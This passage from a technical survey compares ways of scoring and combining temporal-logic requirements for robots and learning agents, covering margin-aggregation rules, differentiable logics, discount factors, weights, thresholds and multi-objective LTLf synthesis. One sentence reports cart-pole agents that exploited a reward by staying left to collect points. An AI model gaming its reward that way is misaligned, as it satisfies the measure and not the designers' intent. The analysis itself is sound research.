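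The minimum lacks this property, as does every other associative and idempotent rule. Such a rule reduces both (1, 1, 1 + ε) and (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε) to the margins (1, 1 + ε), although the second list has one more improved part than the first.

Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore give up associativity and combine the whole list of margins ρᵢ at once. Let m be the lowest margin and rᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m. The combined margin is

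- the average of the ρᵢ with weights e^(−νrᵢ), if m > 0,
- the average of the numbers m·e^(rᵢ) with weights e^(νrᵢ), if m < 0, and
- 0, if m = 0.

The lowest margin has the largest weight, and the rule approaches the minimum as the parameter ν grows. In the second case, all the numbers m·e^(rᵢ) are negative, so a requirement that holds cannot offset one that fails.

This rule can still penalise progress. Suppose there are two requirements, one with a margin of −1, and ν = 3, the value used in the paper's experiments. As the other margin rises from −1 to −0.63, the combined margin rises from −1 to about −0.92. It then falls to −0.97 when the second requirement is just met, and tends back to −1 as the second margin keeps growing. A robot that goes from nearly meeting the second requirement to meeting it therefore gets a lower combined margin.

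Varnai and Dimarogonas show that their other requirements make this unavoidable. The combined margin must have the right sign, lie between the lowest and highest margins, be smooth wherever the lowest margin is unique, and double when all margins double. Smoothness forces the combined margin to follow the lowest margin alone near the point where the lowest margin changes sign. Because the combined margin scales with the individual margins, the same must happen when the other margins are very large relative to the lowest.

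They tested the rule on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to each of two regions within four seconds. The learning algorithm could settle on either of two plans, one of which required the robot to exceed its maximum speed. The table shows the percentage of 25 runs that found the feasible plan, with different amounts of guidance during exploration:

| Rule | No guidance | Weak | Strong |
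|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic and geometric means | 48 | 28 | 92 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's rule | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Their rule led to a satisfied task 20 to 25 per cent faster than the minimum did, but without guidance the minimum led to the feasible plan more often. They conjecture that the rule based on means often failed because it rewards raising individual margins too much. They also suspect that its jumps do not suit the algorithm, so the experiment does not show that compensation was the cause. The cart-pole agents of Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, which stayed on the left to collect 2 per step, are a clearer case of exploiting a reward, but the problem there was the sizes of the rewards, not the rule for "and".

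Differentiable logics use similar rules to turn logical formulas into training objectives for neural networks. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compare several of these logics using a proof assistant, software that checks proofs mechanically. None of the logics has every property the researchers consider desirable. For example, DL2 adds up penalties, so it has shadow-lifting but counts a repeated requirement twice. Varnai and Dimarogonas's rule is associative only in the limit as ν approaches infinity, where it becomes the minimum and loses shadow-lifting.

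*Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) suggests using two versions of each connective, one classical and one with shadow-lifting. The fuzzy logics that Affeldt and colleagues study already have two kinds of "and", which in product logic are the minimum and the product. Someone writing a specification could use the minimum where requirements may overlap and the product where each should contribute separately.

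The product has done well in training. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) reports that a network learning to add handwritten digits reached 91.7 per cent accuracy with the product and 82.9 per cent with the minimum. The paper attributes the gap to the minimum passing a learning signal only to its lowest input. But the two versions also used different rules for "or", so the rule for "and" may not account for the whole difference. Computing the same product through logarithms gave 90.5 per cent, which suggests that differences of about one point mean little.

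*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) also reports that the product is generally the best fuzzy rule. But on one version of the addition task, the product missed the best solution in two of ten runs because it treats different proofs of the same statement as independent. These experiments measure how well a network learns and do not involve time, so we cannot use them to decide how to rank the robot's traces.

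### The discount factor as a time scale

With the minimum, raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 moves B from last place to first:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.135 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.07 |

A larger λ reduces the penalty for B's late delivery, but it also reduces the credit for a short dry stretch at the start. As λ tends to 1, the scores tend to 0, 1 and 0, which are the truth values of the formula in ordinary LTL.

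B overtakes A near λ = 0.911. The value at which B overtakes C depends on the combination rule, and is about 0.944 for the minimum, 0.936 for the product and 0.911 for the average. At λ = 0.93, a specifier who uses the average therefore gets B as the best trace, while one who uses the minimum or the product gets C.

It is easier to choose a discount factor λ by asking what delay should halve the value of a delivery, since few people could say whether they prefer 0.93 or 0.95. The value halves after about 7 steps for λ = 0.9, 12 for λ = 0.944 and 69 for λ = 0.99.

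The ranking also depends on the length of a step. Suppose the robot's log merges every two positions into one. B's first delivery is then at position 9, and C's first wet position is 3. With λ still at 0.9, the minimum is 0.39 for B and 0.27 for C, so B now comes first even though the robots' behaviour is the same. Replacing λ with λ² = 0.81 restores the original order.

### Scales, weights and thresholds

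Applying a strictly increasing function to the final values keeps the order of the traces but may change the order of policies ranked by expected value. For example, a policy that always produces a trace of value 0.5 has an expected value of 0.5, while one that has a 40 per cent chance of value 1 and otherwise gets 0 has an expected value of 0.4. If we square the values of the traces, the expected values become 0.25 and 0.4, and the second policy ranks higher.

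Only functions of the form ax + b with a > 0 preserve every such comparison. To see why, note that a certain value v has the same expected value as a chance v of getting 1 and otherwise 0. A function f preserves this tie only if

f(v) = v·f(1) + (1 − v)·f(0),

which is a straight line. Maximising the expected value thus assumes that a trace of value 0.5 is exactly as good as a coin toss between complete success and complete failure. Neither a fuzzy degree nor a discounted delay has this meaning automatically. The worst-case approach avoids the problem, because it depends only on the order of the values.

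Rescaling the parts before combining them can change even the order of the traces. If we square the values of both G ¬w and F d, the minimum and the product rank the traces as before, but the average now ranks B above C, by 0.51 to 0.35. The minimum is sure to keep the order only if all parts are rescaled in the same way. Suppose a robot is 0.3 metres inside its permitted zone and has 20 percentage points more charge than it needs. The minimum is 0.3, so the robot can improve its score only by moving further inside. If the designer measures in centimetres, the margins are 30 and 20, and the robot can improve its score only by charging. Varnai and Dimarogonas's condition that doubling all margins doubles the result does not prevent this, because the change of unit rescales only one margin.

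Converting measurements to labels between 0 and 1 removes the units, but the designer still has to choose a range. At 5 metres from a target, "near" could be 0.5 if the scale ends at 10 metres and 0.95 if it ends at 100.

The range can also disable a safety rule. Adalat and Belardinelli give a fixed penalty after a safety violation to stop an agent from recovering a positive return after, for example, running a red light. If a monitor counts "always dry" as violated only when its value reaches 0, but the label for the wettest possible floor has a dryness of 0.01, the penalty never applies.

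The ranking can be just as sensitive to weights on whole formulas. If G ¬w has weight p and F d has weight 1 − p, with λ = 0.9, C comes first at p = 0.5, but B comes first as soon as p exceeds about 0.52. Sometimes no weights give the desired result. If three plans have the score pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), one of the first two always has a weighted average of at least 0.5, so the balanced plan never comes first, although it does when plans are ranked by their minimum score.

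With a threshold, a small change in λ can change which traces are accepted. Suppose the owner accepts a trace if the minimum of its two values is at least 0.5. At λ = 0.905, only C passes. At λ = 0.906, all three traces fail, and none passes until λ reaches about 0.965, where B does. Thresholds also affect the choice between policies. If we maximise the probability of getting at least 0.5, the policy that always gets 0.5 is optimal. If the threshold is 0.51, that policy never reaches it, and the one with a 40 per cent chance of value 1 is better.

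### Priorities and constraints instead of weights

A designer who doesn't want to set how much of one requirement to trade for another can rank the requirements and use the second only to break ties in the first. Graded values rarely tie, so the second requirement rarely has any effect. At λ = 0.9, postponing the first wet position from 50 to 51 raises the value of G ¬w by only about 0.0005, but this outweighs any delay in deliveries. Rounding the first value to a few grades would produce more ties, but the designer would then have to choose the thresholds between grades.

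Xuan and Wang instead set a minimum probability τ for the constraint ψ and maximise the probability of the objective φ. In their example, where the agent must choose between the two formulas at the second starting point, the best probability of φ is 1.5 − τ for any τ between 0.5 and 1. Raising τ by one percentage point therefore lowers the best probability of φ by one percentage point. This rate follows from the MDP and is not chosen by the designer.

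Weights could not reliably produce the same policy. At the second starting point, the agent would always choose ψ if ψ had the larger weight and never if φ did. With equal weights, all these policies would tie. With τ = 0.9, the optimal policy satisfies ψ with probability exactly 0.9. A constraint does not reward satisfying ψ more often than the threshold requires, so the designer has to choose a τ at which the remaining violations are acceptable.

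### When not all objectives can hold

Another option is to keep every requirement Boolean and grade only how many of them the system satisfies. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, do this for LTLf, which is LTL on finite traces. Each objective has a weight, and they define three ways to choose a strategy against a hostile environment:

- **Max-guarantee** maximises the total weight of the objectives that hold on every trace.
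- **Max-observation** maximises the lowest total weight on any trace, and different traces may satisfy different objectives.
- **Incremental max-observation** does the same again after every history, so it takes advantage of mistakes by the environment.

In their example, a robot has five rooms to visit, all with the same weight. One path always leads to Room 1. On the other path, the environment decides whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. Under max-guarantee, the robot goes to Room 1, the only room it can guarantee in advance. Under max-observation, it takes the other path, which always leads to two rooms. If the robot then finds a way from Room 2 to Rooms 4 and 5, ordinary max-observation allows it to go either there or to Room 3, because the rule ensures only two rooms. The incremental version sends it to Rooms 4 and 5, for a total of three.

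Cao and colleagues solve these problems by building an automaton for each objective and running the automata side by side. For max-observation, they start with the highest possible total and check whether the system can force the game into a state where the satisfied objectives reach that total. If not, they try the next lower total. All three versions are 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTLf synthesis.

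The experiments covered 1,145 specifications that no strategy can satisfy completely. Within five minutes per specification, max-guarantee solved 1,060, and the versions of max-observation solved between 1,005 and 1,008. Max-observation achieved a higher value than max-guarantee on only 16 specifications, so the distinction rarely mattered on these benchmarks.

The weights still let some objectives compensate for others, but only completed objectives count, so an agent gets no partial credit for almost reaching a room. If Room 1 has weight 1 and the others 0.4 each, an agent following max-observation chooses Room 1, because the two rooms on the other path are worth only 0.8 together. If the others have weight 0.6 each, it chooses the other path, which is then worth 1.2. Cao and colleagues also show how to require certain objectives on every trace and use the weights only for the rest.

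*Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) uses no weights. It computes every maximal set of objectives that a strategy can guarantee, and someone can then choose between the sets. A strategy that guarantees a set also guarantees every subset, so a short formula can describe many sets at once. In an example with three objectives, the formula "not 1 or not 3" means that the system can guarantee any combination that does not include both objectives 1 and 3, so the maximal sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

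Weinhuber and colleagues report that their method is up to a hundred times faster than checking the sets separately, but in their table of representative results, speedups of that size occur only on tiny examples. Where separate checks take more than a second, their method is 1.6 to 13 times faster. The list of sets may also be too long for a person to use, since ten objectives can have up to 252 maximal sets. The list contains only guarantees made in advance, so in the five-room example, where the only maximal set is {Room 1}, it would not show that the robot can always visit two rooms.

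### Learning the parameters from preferences

The owner could compare traces instead of choosing numbers, and let an algorithm find parameters that fit the comparisons. For example, if λ is 0.9 and the owner prefers C to B and B to A, the weight p on G ¬w must lie between about 0.39 and 0.52. Almagor, Avni and Kupferman use a similar method to generate constants, but start from traces with given values.

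Different weights in this range can still rank other traces differently. For example, a trace with its first delivery at position 2 and its first wet position at 4 beats C if p is below about 0.46 and loses to C if p is higher. The owner's answers do not determine which ranking is right, so the algorithm would need the owner to compare this pair as well.

Some preferences cannot be expressed by any choice of parameters. An owner who minds repeated visits to wet floor may prefer A, which has only one wet position, to C. But A and C have the same value for F d, and C has the higher value for G ¬w at every λ because its first wet position comes later. So no choice of λ or weights can put A ahead of C, and neither can the minimum or the product. The owner has to change the formula instead. Replacing G ¬w with FG ¬w gives A, B and C scores of 0.66, 0.135 and 0.52 under the minimum at λ = 0.9,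 which puts A first.

Comparisons between single traces are also not enough to determine how to choose between risky policies, because any increasing rescaling of the values fits those comparisons equally well. To set the scale, the owner has to compare options that involve chance, such as getting a trace like C for certain and having a 40 per cent chance of a perfect one.
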